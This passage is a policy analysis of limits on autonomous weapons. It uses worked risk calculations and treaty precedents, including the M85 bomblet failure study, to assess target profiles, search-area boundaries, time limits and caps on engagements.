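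Designers might try to avoid the problem by building a profile of enemy combatants instead of people in general. Article 36 doubts that any marker would be reliable, because people who must not be attacked can also wear uniforms or carry rifles, and patterns of behaviour produce errors too. It also warns that officials can slip into using cruder markers, and cites the suggestion that American assessments of drone strikes assumed that men of military age were combatants. Software trained on biased data could learn a similar rule without anyone writing it. The group would prefer a ban on all profiles that represent people. It mentions a weaker rule that would allow such profiles only where the user has effectively excluded civilians, but this would not protect soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

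Existing treaties offer some precedent for treating people and objects differently. The ICRC points out that states banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and lasers designed to blind people but not lasers that damage equipment. These precedents show that a line between people and objects is workable, and that armies have kept the technology for use against equipment. They are weaker evidence that every weapon triggered by detecting people is as dangerous as a mine. Opponents can reply that mines became notorious partly because they remain active for years, whereas a gun can be switched off after half an hour. Article 36 accepts that the line would still let a weapon kill a tank's crew, because it objects to profiles that identify people as targets, not to all harm from attacks on objects.

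### Defence against a massed attack

A government that wants to keep such weapons can argue that human operators would be too slow to stop a massed assault. Suppose 120 soldiers run across 400 metres of open ground at two metres a second, taking 200 seconds. The defenders have four remotely operated guns, and each operator needs eight seconds to judge and engage one attacker. Each operator can stop 25 attackers, so the four can stop 100 and the other 20 get through. Five operators could stop all 120. But against 1,200 attackers the defenders would need 48 operators, and few outposts could provide that many.

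The argument is serious, but it does not show that the gun has to choose its own targets. An officer who can see the assault could order the gun to fire on that formation and decide when it starts. If the gun could keep to that formation, this would probably count as an attack on a specific group of targets under the definition in the 2026 elements, and so fall outside the rules on autonomous weapons. Mistakes about surrender would also be most numerous in a massed assault. If the attack collapses halfway, dozens of people may be wounded or raising their hands at once, and a gun fast enough to stop the assault could kill them before anyone switches it off.

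According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate cited air defence when objecting to a requirement for continuous human control. This example does not count against either of the ICRC's limits on targets, because an incoming missile is a military objective by nature and is not a person.

### Examining a particular profile

The aircraft that searches the plain for air-defence radars has a fairly good target profile, but an assessor should still ask what else on the plain transmits a similar signal. The manufacturer may not know about the weather station on the eastern ridge, so the assessor also needs a survey of the area. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates the weapon without knowing whether anything other than the enemy's military vehicles could trigger it, or if the user can reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes.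 The number of objects within reach that could wrongly trigger the weapon depends on the area.

The assessor should then ask how easily the enemy could imitate the profile. If the enemy copies the radar's pulses with a cheap transmitter, the attacker may only lose the aircraft. But if the transmitter is in a farmyard, the aircraft may kill the family who live there. The enemy would share the blame, but the attacker must still take precautions, and the ICRC says a user has to understand, among other things, how the weapon reacts to deception. A profile that combines several readings is usually harder to fake. For example, an aircraft that required both the radar signal and the outline of a launcher would ignore the transmitter in the farmyard.

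The enemy can also disguise its forces as something the weapon spares. If the weapon spares vehicles marked with a red cross, the enemy may paint that emblem on a troop carrier. This would be unlawful, and it would put real ambulances at risk once the attackers stopped trusting the emblem.

Finally, the assessor should ask whether the target's status could change without changing the sensor readings. For a radar this is unlikely within forty minutes, although friendly troops might capture the site and leave the radar running. For a hotel or a bus it can happen at any moment. If the status could change, the user needs another source of information, such as an observer who can see the target and call off the strike. Without one, the profile is inadequate for any search that might continue after the user's information is out of date.

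### When a narrow profile is a poor limit

An assessor should judge a target profile by what fits it in the area of use. Suppose an army narrows a profile from "any lorry" to "six-wheeled lorries of one model with a canvas cover". Very few lorries in the world fit the new profile, but if an aid agency bought twelve of them as army surplus and keeps them in the town where the weapon will search, the weapon could attack them. The profile "any vessel longer than 100 metres" is much broader, but it is a better limit in a stretch of sea where patrols have found only enemy warships, as long as the patrols' information remains accurate.

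A narrower target profile also makes the weapon miss more of its intended targets, as Article 36 points out. If the profile specifies canvas-covered lorries, the weapon will not attack lorries whose covers the enemy has removed. The staff may then hurriedly loosen the profile or launch more weapons to get the same result, and either could cancel the gain in safety.

No amount of narrowing the target profile solves the problem of changing status. Even if the profile recognised a single bus by its number plate, the weapon would still hit the nurses at 10:12. The profile also doesn't limit what the explosion reaches. A weapon may correctly identify a troop carrier parked beside a school, and the explosion may still hit the school.

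Designers can also narrow a profile by adding exceptions, such as "do not fire if an ambulance is nearby". The group Article 36 objects that this reverses the legal presumption that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, because it protects them only when a sensor recognises them as protected. Many vehicles serve as ambulances without clear markings. Exceptions may also tempt commanders to use a weapon in places where they would otherwise hold back. The group is less worried by simple cases, such as a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. It suggests that users estimate civilian harm as if the exceptions will not work, so a commander should not approve a launch that is acceptable only if the software notices the ambulance.

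## Limits on area and surroundings

Shrinking a search area usually makes it safer, because the weapon can reach fewer objects. But size is a poor guide for comparing different places. Fifty square kilometres of desert may contain one vehicle that a drone could mistake for its target, while one square kilometre of a town may contain hundreds. An assessor needs to know how many civilians and other legally protected people and objects the weapon will encounter inside the boundary.

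Existing law sets no maximum area. In their 2021 study of that law, Boulanin and colleagues leave open how far away a user may be when making the assessments it requires.

### The expected number of false matches

Take an invented case. A drone searches farmland for army lorries at 100 kilometres an hour, and its camera covers a strip half a kilometre wide, so it searches 50 square kilometres in an hour. Each square kilometre contains two civilian vehicles that look roughly like army lorries, and the drone therefore meets 100 of them. Suppose it wrongly matches 1 per cent of such vehicles to its target profile, a rate that only trials with civilian vehicles can establish. The expected number of false matches is:

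speed × width × time × density × false-match rate = 100 × 0.5 × 1 × 2 × 0.01 = 1

One false match per flight is an average, so some flights would produce none and others two or three. If each vehicle independently has a 1 per cent chance of being falsely matched, the chance of the drone passing all 100 without an error is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one false match is about 63 per cent. If the drone carries a single warhead, it also has a 63 per cent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle, provided it doesn't find a real army lorry first.

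Now suppose there are only 0.02 similar vehicles per square kilometre. The drone searches the same 50 square kilometres but meets one such vehicle, so the expected number of false matches falls to 0.01, a hundred times lower than before. Over a hundred such flights, however, the chance of at least one false match would again be 63 per cent.

No treaty specifies which of these figures is acceptable. The first is very hard to defend. A commander who expects one false match per flight can reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, and the ICRC considers such an attack indiscriminate. The second is debatable, and the answer may depend on whether the commander could easily have located that one vehicle.

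The formula multiplies its inputs, so errors in them multiply too. If there are twice as many vehicles as the staff thought, and the drone's error rate at dusk is three times its rate in tests, the expected number rises from one to six. The assessor should therefore repeat the calculation with pessimistic values.

### When the simple calculation goes wrong

The figure of 63 per cent assumes that the 100 encounters are independent, which may not be true of repeated passes over the same ground. Suppose the commander confines the drone to 10 square kilometres of the same farmland but still lets it search for an hour. It now looks at 20 vehicles five times each. If its errors come from passing conditions such as glare, each look carries a new risk of error. The expected number of false matches is still one, so the smaller area has not reduced the risk. If instead the software always misidentifies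 certain vehicles and never the rest, the extra passes add no risk. The expected number of vehicles falsely matched is then 0.2, with an 18 per cent chance of at least one. The real figure probably lies between these two cases.

Vehicles can also resemble one another. If all 100 belong to an aid convoy and are the same model, the drone may match either all of them or none. The average is still one false match, but there is now a 1 per cent chance of 100 false matches, and a commander who looked only at the average would miss the risk of an attack on the whole convoy.

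Moving traffic is a bigger problem for small areas. Suppose 300 civilian lorries an hour cross a square kilometre on a road at 60 kilometres an hour. Each takes a minute to cross, so an aerial photograph would show about five, and the user would expect 0.05 false matches. But a drone that circles there for an hour and sees every lorry would encounter 300. The expected number of false matches is then three, and the chance of at least one is 95 per cent. This square kilometre is more dangerous than the 50 square kilometres of farmland, but the user could only discover that by counting traffic over time.

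An average density also doesn't show where the vehicles are. If all 100 vehicles on the farmland are in one market village covering a square kilometre, excluding the village removes the whole risk and reduces the search area by 2 per cent. Boulanin and colleagues describe exclusions that users can program around schools, hospitals and other places where civilians are likely to be. A well-placed exclusion can reduce the risk much more than trimming the outer boundary, as long as the market hasn't moved.

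A weapon that never made a false match could still kill bystanders. A warhead that endangers everyone within 50 metres covers about 0.008 square kilometres. In a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, spread evenly, about 39 people would be inside that area. On farmland with 20 people per square kilometre, the average would be 0.16. The user has to add this harm to the harm from false matches.

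### How boundaries fail

The most dependable boundaries are physical. For example, metal stops can keep a gun bolted to a post from turning towards a village, without relying on a map. Users can also control a weapon's movements remotely and leave only the targeting to the machine. A free-flying drone usually depends on software that compares its calculated position with a stored boundary. If the drone reaches the boundary, the software turns it back, disarms it or destroys it. The software boundary works only if the calculated position is right.

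Most drones calculate their position from satellite signals, such as GPS, which are very weak by the time they reach the ground. An enemy can jam them by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The drone's computer can usually detect that it has lost the signal, so designers can make the drone disarm when this happens. Spoofing is more dangerous, because the enemy transmits imitation signals that produce a false position. If the calculated position is two kilometres south of the real one, the drone can fly two kilometres beyond its northern boundary without triggering a fail-safe that depends on that position, because the software still places the drone inside.

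The no-strike list fails in the same way. For the aircraft hunting radars on the ten-by-ten-kilometre plain, the list included a clinic on the plain's northern edge. If the aircraft's calculated position is two kilometres off, the spot it avoids will be two kilometres from the clinic. An assessor shouldn't count the boundary and the no-strike list as independent safeguards when one fault can defeat both.

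A drone without satellite signals can estimate its position from its own movements since the last reliable fix, but small errors accumulate. If the error grows by 2 per cent of the distance flown, it reaches one kilometre after half an hour at 100 kilometres an hour. A camera that compares the ground with stored images can correct this drift, though open water and fresh snow offer few features to match.

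Disarming a drone that loses track of its position protects civilians, but it also lets the enemy defend itself easily by jamming the drone's navigation. An army that faces constant jamming will be tempted to let its drones fly on armed. The assessor should therefore find out how long the drone may fly armed without a reliable position fix, and calculate how far it could stray in that time.

A drone can cause harm outside its boundary even when its navigation works perfectly. The farmland drone's camera covers 250 metres to each side, so the drone could stay inside the boundary and attack a vehicle outside it. The boundary therefore has to apply to the target's position as well as the drone's. A target can also drive out of the area during the attack. At 72 kilometres an hour, a vehicle travels 200 metres in a ten-second dive, and the warhead may throw fragments another 50 metres.

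The usual remedy is to draw the programmed boundary well inside the real one. Allowing one kilometre for drift, 200 metres for a moving target and 50 metres for fragments gives a margin of 1,250 metres. On the plain, that would leave a square 7.5 kilometres across, or 56 of the original 100 square kilometres. Few commanders would want to give up 44 per cent of their search area. They could instead use a wide margin beside a village and a narrow one beside empty land, provided they have checked that the land is empty.

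The margin doesn't help if spoofing shifts the drone's reported position by more than that distance, so the assessor should also ask what the drone could reach if the boundary failed completely. With fuel for another 50 kilometres, it could end up anywhere in a circle of about 7,900 square kilometres. A city in that circle is a reason to require a second safeguard that works without satellites, such as a timer that disarms the warhead, though the city's presence alone doesn't make the launch unlawful.

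### Sea, desert, front line and town

The densities in this table are invented, but the differences between them are plausible. The false-match rate is 1 per cent throughout.

| Setting | Similar civilian objects per square kilometre | Number met in 50 square kilometres | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Desert | 0.02 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Evacuated front line | 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 |
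| Town | 200 | 10,000 | 100 |

On these figures, the drone could search 500 square kilometres of open sea before the expected number of false matches reached 0.01. In the town, it could search only 5,000 square metres, less than a football pitch, before reaching the same number. Over an hour in the town, it would make a false match every 36 seconds on average.

The open sea has few objects that could be confused with a warship, and many merchant ships broadcast their identity. But a strait or a fishing ground can be as crowded as a road, and a mistake at sea may affect far more people. Suppose the only vessel the weapon might meet is a ferry with 500 people on board, and the chance of a false match is 1 in 1,000. The expected number of people on ships hit by mistake is then 0.5. For a car in the desert carrying three people, the expected number is only 0.03, even though the chance of a false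 match is ten times as high, at 1 in 100.

Desert traffic gathers on a few tracks and around wells. A drone that looks for army lorries will probably search those places, so it will encounter far more civilian vehicles than it would if traffic were spread evenly across the desert.

Many residents have left the front line, but those who remain may not appear in anyone's records. Volunteers drive in to evacuate them, often in vans like those the soldiers use. The side using the weapon also has vehicles there. Jamming makes a software boundary less dependable, and it tends to be heaviest at the front, where an army may most want to use the weapon.

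Using the same false-match rate for all four settings understates the rate for the town, where buildings and parked vehicles hide parts of an object from the camera.

### Keeping civilians out

Instead of choosing an empty area, an army can try to clear people from an area with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings. Boulanin and colleagues point out that somebody must enforce an exclusion zone as well as declare it. Declaring it does not protect, for example, a fishing crew that never hears the announcement.

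Even a warning that works well may leave too many people behind. If 95 per cent of the vehicles leave a district that had 200 per square kilometre, ten per square kilometre remain, five times as many as on the farmland where the drone was expected to make one false match an hour. The people who stay are often old, ill or without transport, and they are still civilians. Those who leave use the same few roads, which may be the most dangerous places for some hours after the warning. The commander should either wait until that traffic has cleared or exclude the roads from the search.

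Keeping an area empty also requires knowledge of the land around it. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 40 kilometres during a forty-minute search. To be sure that no car could enter the ten-by-ten-kilometre plain in that time, the user would have to know about every car within 40 kilometres of its edges, an area of about 6,700 square kilometres. If vehicles cannot leave the roads, guarded roadblocks greatly reduce this task. Bruun (2024), in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports that experts at a SIPRI exercise wanted users to have reliable information about civilian movements in the wider area as well as recent information about the target area.

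Boulanin and colleagues stress that fences and warnings do not relieve the user of the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Around minefields, these measures did not protect civilians well enough. A closed zone is good evidence that the area was empty when it was closed, but only patrols or continuous observation can show that it is still empty.

### Barring use near civilians

Governments disagree about whether to prohibit autonomous weapons wherever civilians are present. Bruun reports that Costa Rica, Palestine, Pakistan and the ICRC are concerned that civilians could trigger the weapon simply by being there. Proportionality is also harder to judge in advance where civilians are moving about. The United States replied in 2023 that such a restriction could be "counterproductive from a humanitarian perspective". Its example was the defence of a populated area, where an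 accurate autonomous weapon with a small warhead might endanger civilians less than other weapons would.

In a January 2024 exercise, SIPRI put the question to 22 experts, most of them specialists in IHL. One imaginary weapon was a drone that could hunt tanks for two hours without radio contact. Most experts accepted its use where there were no civilians. When the organizers added the possible presence of civilians, all the experts wanted stricter controls, and they disagreed over whether any controls would be enough. The drone's operating area was 20 square kilometres in every version, so the size of the area cannot explain why their assessments changed. The exercise measured opinions rather than harm, but the experts advise governments on such decisions.

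Another version of the drone attacked pick-up trucks in military use, with an accuracy of 88 per cent. Bruun does not say what share of the errors would be false matches. In the worst case, the drone would wrongly match 12 per cent of the civilian pick-ups it met. If there were two civilian pick-ups per square kilometre, it would meet 40 in its range and make 4.8 false matches, even if it looked at each only once. At 0.02 per square kilometre, it would make 0.048. More than half of the experts opposed ever using autonomous weapons against targets like these, whose status depends on how someone is using them.

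Some supporters of a ban argued that a weapon in a populated area is acceptable only if a person supervises it live and can intervene. The exercise did not class a weapon supervised this way as autonomous. Other supporters accepted that lawful uses near civilians might exist, but thought them too rare to justify the general risk. Opponents of a ban preferred tighter limits on time and area, and some would have allowed an attack on a target valuable enough to justify more civilian harm.

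A target's high value can justify accepting more harm to people near it, but does little to justify using a weapon that is likely to hit the wrong target. Under the rule of proportionality, destroying an important headquarters can justify more harm to people nearby than destroying a lorry can. But if the weapon hits a baker's van by mistake, the attacker gains nothing that could justify the deaths.

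The American argument is most convincing for defence against rockets. Thousands of people may live below the interceptor's path, but almost nothing else in the sky resembles an incoming rocket, so the main danger is falling debris. A ban on all use near civilians would prohibit a defence that protects those same people. The argument is much weaker for a drone that attacks vehicles in city streets, because the same drone could be used with a person approving each strike.

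A ban would also need a definition of "present". If one shepherd's pick-up in 50 square kilometres counts as civilian presence, the ban would cover most of the world's land. Bruun cites a narrower model, the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons, which prohibits attacks with air-delivered incendiary weapons on military objectives "located within a concentration of civilians". A similar rule for autonomous weapons would cover towns and refugee camps, while only the general law of war would protect the shepherd. Governments would still argue about how many people make a concentration, but commanders could easily apply the rule in most places.

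Recent drafts have not gone even that far. The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS called for a defined perimeter to minimize the likelihood of harm to civilians, which implies that some may be within reach. In August 2026 the ICRC asked governments to add two provisions, but neither would ban use near civilians as such. Yet armed forces already use these weapons mostly where civilians are absent or excluded, according to the ICRC's position paper, so a ban on using them in towns would probably restrict most armies little now. It would restrict them more if they came to rely on autonomous drones in urban fighting.

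Boulanin and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that when targets are among a concentration of civilians, a user cannot foresee the effects from planning assumptions alone and needs other controls, such as limits on area and time, and live supervision throughout. This is a sensible presumption for any weapon that seeks out vehicles or people on the ground. To overcome it, the user would need either a supervisor who can see each target and has time to stop the strike, or evidence that there is almost nothing in the area that the weapon could mistake for a target. The user cannot get such evidence in most towns, and an enemy who can jam the supervisor's link can prevent the supervision.

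## Limits on time and on the number of engagements

People may enter an empty site after the user looks at it and before the weapon strikes. Boulanin and colleagues describe the wider worry as a growing distance in time, space and understanding between a decision to use force and its consequences. A time limit shortens that distance, but it is adequate only if the weapon stops before the information behind the decision goes out of date. The assessor should start with whichever fact is likely to change first. For example, a radar site may remain a military objective for weeks while farm workers walk in and out of it every day, so the assessor should start with the workers' movements.

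### How fast information goes out of date

Suppose a photograph shows no civilians at a radar site, and the staff know that civilians enter it on average once every two hours, at random times. In any one minute, the chance that somebody enters is about 1 in 120. The chance that nobody enters for *t* minutes is 119/120 multiplied by itself *t* times, which is very close to e^(−*t*/120), where e is about 2.718. The chance that at least one civilian has entered is therefore:

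1 − e^(−*t*/120)

| Time since the photograph | Chance that a civilian has entered |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 5% |
| 15 minutes | 12% |
| 30 minutes | 22% |
| 1 hour | 39% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours | 86% |

The risk that a civilian has entered the area grows gradually from the first minute after the photograph, and the user has to decide how much risk to accept. A commander who wants to keep it below 5 per cent has about six minutes. The law sets no such percentage, and a more valuable target can justify a higher one. The 5 per cent applies to a single launch. Over twenty such launches, the chance that a civilian enters during at least one of them is 64 per cent.

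The risk to visitors depends on how the weapon could harm them. Suppose each visitor stays for exactly twenty minutes. If the only danger is the blast from a strike on the radar, only people present at that moment are at risk. They must have arrived in the previous twenty minutes, so the chance that anyone is there levels off at about 15 per cent, however old the photograph is. But if the weapon could mistake a visitor's van for its target, everyone who is there at any point while it is armed is at risk. For a forty-minute search that starts at least twenty minutes after the photograph, the chance that at least one visitor is exposed is 39 per cent, and a longer search raises it further.

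A short time limit therefore does more to prevent false matches than to protect passers-by from the blast. This changes if people arrive and stay, as when a family takes shelter in an empty building and is still there hours later.

### Observation, flight and search

Information starts to age when the camera takes the picture, which may be long before the weapon takes off. Suppose civilians enter the target site of the aircraft that hunts radars on the plain once every two hours on average. The commander's last look was fifteen minutes before launch, the flight takes ten minutes, and the search lasts up to forty. When the aircraft arms itself, the information is already 25 minutes old, and the chance that a civilian has entered is 19 per cent. By the end of a full search it is 42 per cent. The six minutes available under a 5 per cent limit ran out nine minutes before launch, so shortening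 the search would not bring the risk within the limit.

A timer on the weapon usually limits only the search. To shorten the time between the last look at the target area and the end of the flight, the user has to look again just before launch or launch from closer to the target. The user's information keeps getting older during the flight, which is easy to overlook because a disarmed aircraft in transit endangers almost nobody.

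When the timer starts also matters. Suppose a headwind doubles the flight to twenty minutes. If the timer starts when the aircraft arms itself, the search will end 75 minutes after the last observation instead of 65. A timer that starts at launch would account for the headwind, but not for a crew that waits twenty minutes on the ground for permission. A clock time by which the weapon must stop, set from the last observation, is safer. If the photograph was taken at 9:50 and can be relied on for six minutes, the weapon must be safe by 9:56, whatever has delayed it.

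A second drone that photographs the site as the weapon arrives can restart the count, provided a person looks at the new picture and can still cancel the attack. According to the United Nations transcript, Norway's delegate said at the Geneva talks in September 2026 that a decision before activation may be enough in some cases, but that the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires users to reassess as circumstances change.

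### Where the rate comes from

The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of how often civilians arrive. If observers watch a site for six hours and see nobody enter, they can conclude only that the rate is probably no higher than three entries in six hours, or one every two hours. The same reasoning gives an upper bound of 3/*n* after *n* clean trials of a weapon. At the same 5 per cent risk, six empty hours justify a time limit of just six minutes. To justify forty minutes, the observers would need about 39 empty hours.

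An average rate can also mislead when arrivals follow a pattern. If twelve workers arrive at a site at 7:00 every morning and nobody else comes, civilians enter on average once every two hours. The formula gives a 12 per cent chance of an arrival in any quarter of an hour. The true chance is close to zero in the quarter of an hour starting at 3:00 and close to 100 per cent in the one starting at 6:50. At such a site, the start time matters more than the length of the search. The American delegate in Geneva wanted the text to mention adjusting an attack as well as limiting it, because changing its time or place is sometimes the better measure.

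War also disrupts how many people visit a site. Shelling in the next village may bring thirty people to a site that had one visitor a day last week, so the staff should discard an old estimate after any event that could make people move.

### Time limits in older treaties

Governments have agreed on numerical time limits for weapons that stay dangerous after their users leave. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids states to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. In a current of two kilometres an hour, a mine would drift two kilometres in that time, compared with 48 kilometres if it stayed live for a day.

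The one-hour limit starts when control of the mine ends, not when the mine enters the water. The nearest equivalent for a drone would be a limit that starts when it loses its radio link. The same convention sets no specific time limit for anchored mines. They must become harmless as soon as they break loose, but otherwise belligerents promise only to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time".

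The CCW's amended mines protocol, the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), sets several time limits, which depend on the type of mine and who is watching it.

| Type of mine | Condition | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel, scattered by aircraft or artillery | None | At most 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days |
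| Anti-personnel, laid by hand | Outside a marked area | The same |
| Anti-personnel, laid by hand | Inside a marked, fenced and monitored area | No maximum, but troops must clear the mines before abandoning the area or hand it to another state's forces that take over these duties |
| Anti-personnel, throwing fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees | Next to the unit that laid it, which keeps civilians out | 72 hours without a fence |
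| Other mines, scattered by aircraft or artillery | As far as feasible | Until the mine no longer serves its military purpose |

If an army scatters 10,000 anti-personnel mines, up to 1,000 may survive the first 30 days, and up to ten may still be live after 120 days. If a tenth of the mines fail to self-destruct, a back-up feature, such as a battery that runs flat, must disable 99 out of every 100 of those.

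The negotiators sensibly allowed more time where someone was keeping civilians out. But the protocol doesn't tie the 30-day limit to how long a commander's knowledge of the area stays accurate. At a site that civilians enter about every two hours, someone will almost certainly have walked in by the second day. The protocol addresses this with a separate ban on indiscriminate use, so a mine that meets every technical standard can still be unlawful on the day the army lays it.

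Both treaties also made allowances for states that were not ready. The 1907 convention required states without suitable mines to convert their stocks as soon as possible, but set no deadline. The 1996 protocol let states put off the self-destruction standards for their older mines for up to nine years. The 1907 rules cover only mines that explode on contact, so they leave out modern sea mines that react to a ship's magnetism or noise. The convention applies only if every state in the war has joined it, and it has not strictly applied in any war since 1907, but it has influenced customary law on sea mines.

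### The M85, claimed and observed

A time limit also has to work in war. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) studies the M85, an Israeli bomblet with a very short time limit. It weighs 292 grams, and one type of artillery shell scatters 49 of them. Each is meant to explode on impact. If it doesn't, a delay that starts burning as the bomblet arms itself should destroy it fifteen seconds later. Manufacturers and several governments claimed that fewer than 1 per cent failed to explode, and British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed 0.74 per cent.

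The researchers examined places in southern Lebanon that Israel had shelled in 2006. Israel had not released its firing data, so they worked out the number of shells from the empty casings and other parts on the ground. They left out shells that had failed to open properly, and got firm results at three sites.

| Site | Bomblets fired | Unexploded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | 196 at most | 19 | At least 9.6% |
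| CBU 805 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The researchers probably understated the danger to people living nearby. At the third site they excluded 43 more duds from three shells that had opened too low or not at all. With those included, a quarter of the bomblets there failed. Conditions were also favourable, with well-kept ammunition, trained crews and mostly hard ground.

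The choice of sites tends to overstate the failure rate. The researchers drew them from a list of places where clearance teams had already reported unexploded bomblets, so a shell that left none would not have been listed. But if the true failure rate were 1 per cent and the bomblets failed independently, a shell with 49 of them would leave six or more duds only about once in 100,000 firings. A single faulty shell could explain one bad site, but is a less likely explanation for similar results at all three. The sample is too small to give an average for the whole war, but it is strong evidence against the claimed failure rate of less than 1 per cent.

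King and colleagues trace much of the problem to the design of the self-destruct mechanism, which shares an arming sequence and a detonator with the main fuze. Neither can work until the bomblet has completed that sequence. They count at least twenty things that can go wrong before then. Tests seldom reveal this because test bomblets land on hard ground, where the main fuze usually works and the self-destruct mechanism isn't needed.

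A drone's timer does not have to survive ejection from a spinning shell, so the M85's 10 per cent failure rate does not predict how often drone timers will fail. But a drone can have the same kind of weakness. If its timer runs on the computer that also selects its targets, one crash could stop the timer and leave the warhead armed. The assessor should ask whether testers have deliberately made the main system fail to see whether the time limit still holds.

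The failure rate also depends on what testers count as a failure. A presentation by Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines, gives the example of 5,000 test bomblets that leave 350 duds, of which 35 are armed. Counting every dud gives a failure rate of 7 per cent, but a manufacturer who counts only the armed ones can report a "dangerous dud rate" of 0.7 per cent. King and colleagues reject that distinction because rough handling can arm and set off an unarmed dud. A drone manufacturer could similarly count only the drones that attacked something after their time ran out, and leave out those that flew on with a live warhead.

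Norwegian People's Aid republished the study after Lithuania left the treaty that bans cluster munitions. According to its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), no cluster munition now on the market or in development meaningfully alters the findings. The organisation is arguing for the ban, but its point about scale does not depend on any disputed failure rate. Even a 1 per cent failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds from the roughly four million bomblets that fell on southern Lebanon in 2006.

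That treaty, the *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), sets no permitted failure rate. It has separate exemptions for smoke, flares, chaff, electronic effects and air defence. Any other munition that scatters small explosive submunitions is banned unless it meets five conditions. It must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, and each must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target, and have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. The M85 fails the first two conditions. An inspector can check those two by opening the shell and weighing the submunitions, whereas King and colleagues found no reliable way to verify a failure rate.

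The limit of fewer than ten submunitions also caps engagements, since a munition with nine can strike at most nine targets. But the convention does not limit how many such munitions an army may fire.

### Capping the number of engagements

After the chair dropped the limit on the number of engagements from the measures that the GGE on LAWS had drafted in December 2025, several delegations asked for it to be restored. According to the United Nations transcript, Nigeria's delegate called the limit a "concrete and important operational safeguard". Norway's delegate accepted that the broader term "scale of operation" already covered it, but the text also named target types, duration and geographical scope, which are aspects of scale too, and Norway wanted the same practical guidance on engagements. The delegate argued that requiring "some kind of reauthorization" after a set number would keep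 the results in line with what the commander had judged and intended before activation. The ICRC's delegate agreed that mentioning the number was not redundant.

Denmark welcomed the deletion. China wanted to cut more and keep only the limit on types of targets, because it found the other restrictions "quite limiting" and thought different battles needed different measures.

"Scale" covers the number of engagements, but the term is vague enough that a user could avoid addressing that number. A commander who has set a boundary and a stopping time could claim to have limited the scale of the operation, yet leave the weapon free to fire at everything it finds. Press summaries of the text adopted in September mention scale, target types, duration and area, but no cap on engagements. An assessor can still ask for a cap, because there are several legal reasons for one.

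The first strike often makes the user's information about the site worthless. Civilians may have entered only once every two hours before the strike, but ten minutes after it there may be neighbours digging in the rubble, an ambulance and soldiers trying to surrender. A weapon that stays armed will then be searching for targets in conditions that nobody has assessed. This is a good reason to allow only one engagement on land near people and then require a new assessment, even if most of the forty minutes remain.

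The military advantage can also shrink with each strike. Suppose an air force needs to destroy three of five radars to open a corridor for its aircraft. A fourth strike would gain little but might endanger as many civilians as the first. A cap of three strikes stops the attack at the point where proportionality becomes hard to satisfy, which no time limit can do reliably.

A cap also limits the damage from a fault, but a review at the cap is less likely to catch a fault that causes only occasional errors. Suppose a drone carries twelve small munitions, and a person must review the video after every four strikes. If a fault makes the drone choose the wrong target half the time, the chance that all four strikes look correct is 1 in 16, so the reviewer will probably notice. If the drone is wrong one time in twenty, all four strikes will look correct in 81 per cent of cases, and the reviewer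 will probably let it continue. The review does not work if smoke hides the targets or if the reviewer presses "continue" without watching.

A cap on engagements has to cover the whole attack, because 200 drones with one warhead each can make 200 strikes even if each is limited to one. Drones that cannot communicate cannot keep a shared count, so the only dependable way to cap their strikes is to limit the number launched.

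For missile defence, a low cap on engagements could be dangerous. If twelve missiles approach a ship three seconds apart and its gun must stop after eight engagements, the crew has about three seconds to renew permission before the ninth arrives. Norway's wording would allow for this because it lets the user set the number, which could be well above the largest salvo the ship is likely to face. The assessor would then have to ask what besides missiles the gun could hit before reaching the cap.

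### Whether fixed numbers could work

None of the recent drafts sets a maximum duration, as the ICRC has pointed out. The American delegate argued in Geneva that IHL "does not abstractly impose time limits on the operation of weapon systems". The United States proposed borrowing the standard for scattered mines other than anti-personnel mines. Users would, as far as feasible, neutralise or deactivate a weapon once it no longer served the military purpose for which they had activated it.

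This standard would help against weapons that an army has forgotten about. But it depends on whether the attacker still needs the weapon, not on whether the attacker still knows what it might hit. A drone sent to stop the enemy from using a supply road serves its purpose for as long as the enemy might use the road, which could be the rest of the war, but the photograph that justified the launch may be out of date within minutes.

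A single time limit for all autonomous weapons would also fail, because a duration that is acceptable in one place is too long in another. A warship's crew may properly leave a defensive gun on for a six-hour watch in open water, so the limit would have to be at least six hours. At the radar site, the chance that a civilian enters within six hours is 95 per cent. A six-hour limit would therefore give almost no protection on land, and some commanders would take it as permission to run the weapon for the full six hours.

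Numerical limits for narrower classes of weapon are more promising, and the mines protocol offers a model. Governments could agree, for example, that a weapon that attacks vehicles on land must stop within thirty minutes of the last observation, unless soldiers are keeping civilians out. Thirty minutes would still be too long for the radar site, where the risk would reach 22 per cent, so the general duty to foresee the effects would have to stay in force. But the limit would rule out the worst cases, such as a week-long search of a valley, without any argument about what a commander could have known.

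Opponents can fairly reply that mines were an easier case, because they stay where they are and most do only one thing. An autonomous drone may attack radars one day and lorries the next, and a technician can change its timer in seconds, so inspectors could not verify a time limit by looking at the drone. They could count its warheads and measure its battery life, but they would need flight records to check how the timer had been set, and the army would probably keep those secret.

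They would also need evidence that the timer works. To support a failure rate of no more than 1 in 1,000, the figure in the mines protocol, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Drone testers have an advantage because they can fly the same aircraft repeatedly with a dummy warhead, but they would have to include flights with jamming, cold batteries and crashed software.

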